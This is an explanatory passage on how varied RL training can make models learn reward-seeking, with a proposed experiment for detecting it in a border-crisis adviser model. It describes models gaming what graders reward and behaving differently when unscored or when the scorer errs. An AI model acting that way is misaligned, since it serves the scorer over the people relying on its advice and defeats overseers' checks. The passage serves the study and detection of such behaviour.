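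Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure the training pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier mathematical model, presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Training on more kinds of game can favor reward-seeking over learning the tricks of each game. As a rough illustration, suppose a model plays 10,000 practice games. If they are spread evenly over 10 kinds of game, it gets 1,000 chances to learn the tricks of each kind, but only 10 if they are spread over 1,000 kinds. In both cases, it gets 10,000 chances to learn to work out what the scorer rewards, because that helps in every game. In the *Physics of RL* model, enough variety made reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, even when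 it was very unlikely at the start.

Training on varied games should also reinforce good habits, such as considering the other side's options, because they help in many games. The same mechanism could therefore teach a model both general judgment and reward-seeking. Which has more influence on its behaviour probably depends on how easily the model learns each habit and how much reward each one earns. Sound planning may earn as much as guessing what the scorer likes when the scoring is accurate, but guessing earns more in a border game whose referee favours brigades.

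Training on more games won't necessarily stop a model from learning to seek reward. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what each grader will reward gets the same high reward as a model that does the task for the right reasons, so training can't penalise it. The two models behave differently when nobody is scoring them or when the scorer is wrong, and both situations are likely for a decision whose results take years to appear.

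A developer could adapt the o3 experiment to check a trained border adviser. The developer would train one copy on documents saying that wargame referees favour sending brigades while the government prefers mediation, and another copy on documents saying the reverse. Both would then advise on a new crisis, with no mention of a game. If each copy recommended whatever it believed referees favour, then the adviser had learned from its games, at least in part, to please referees. If both gave the same advice, the developer could worry less that the adviser was trying to please referees, but would still need another way to find out whether the advice was good.
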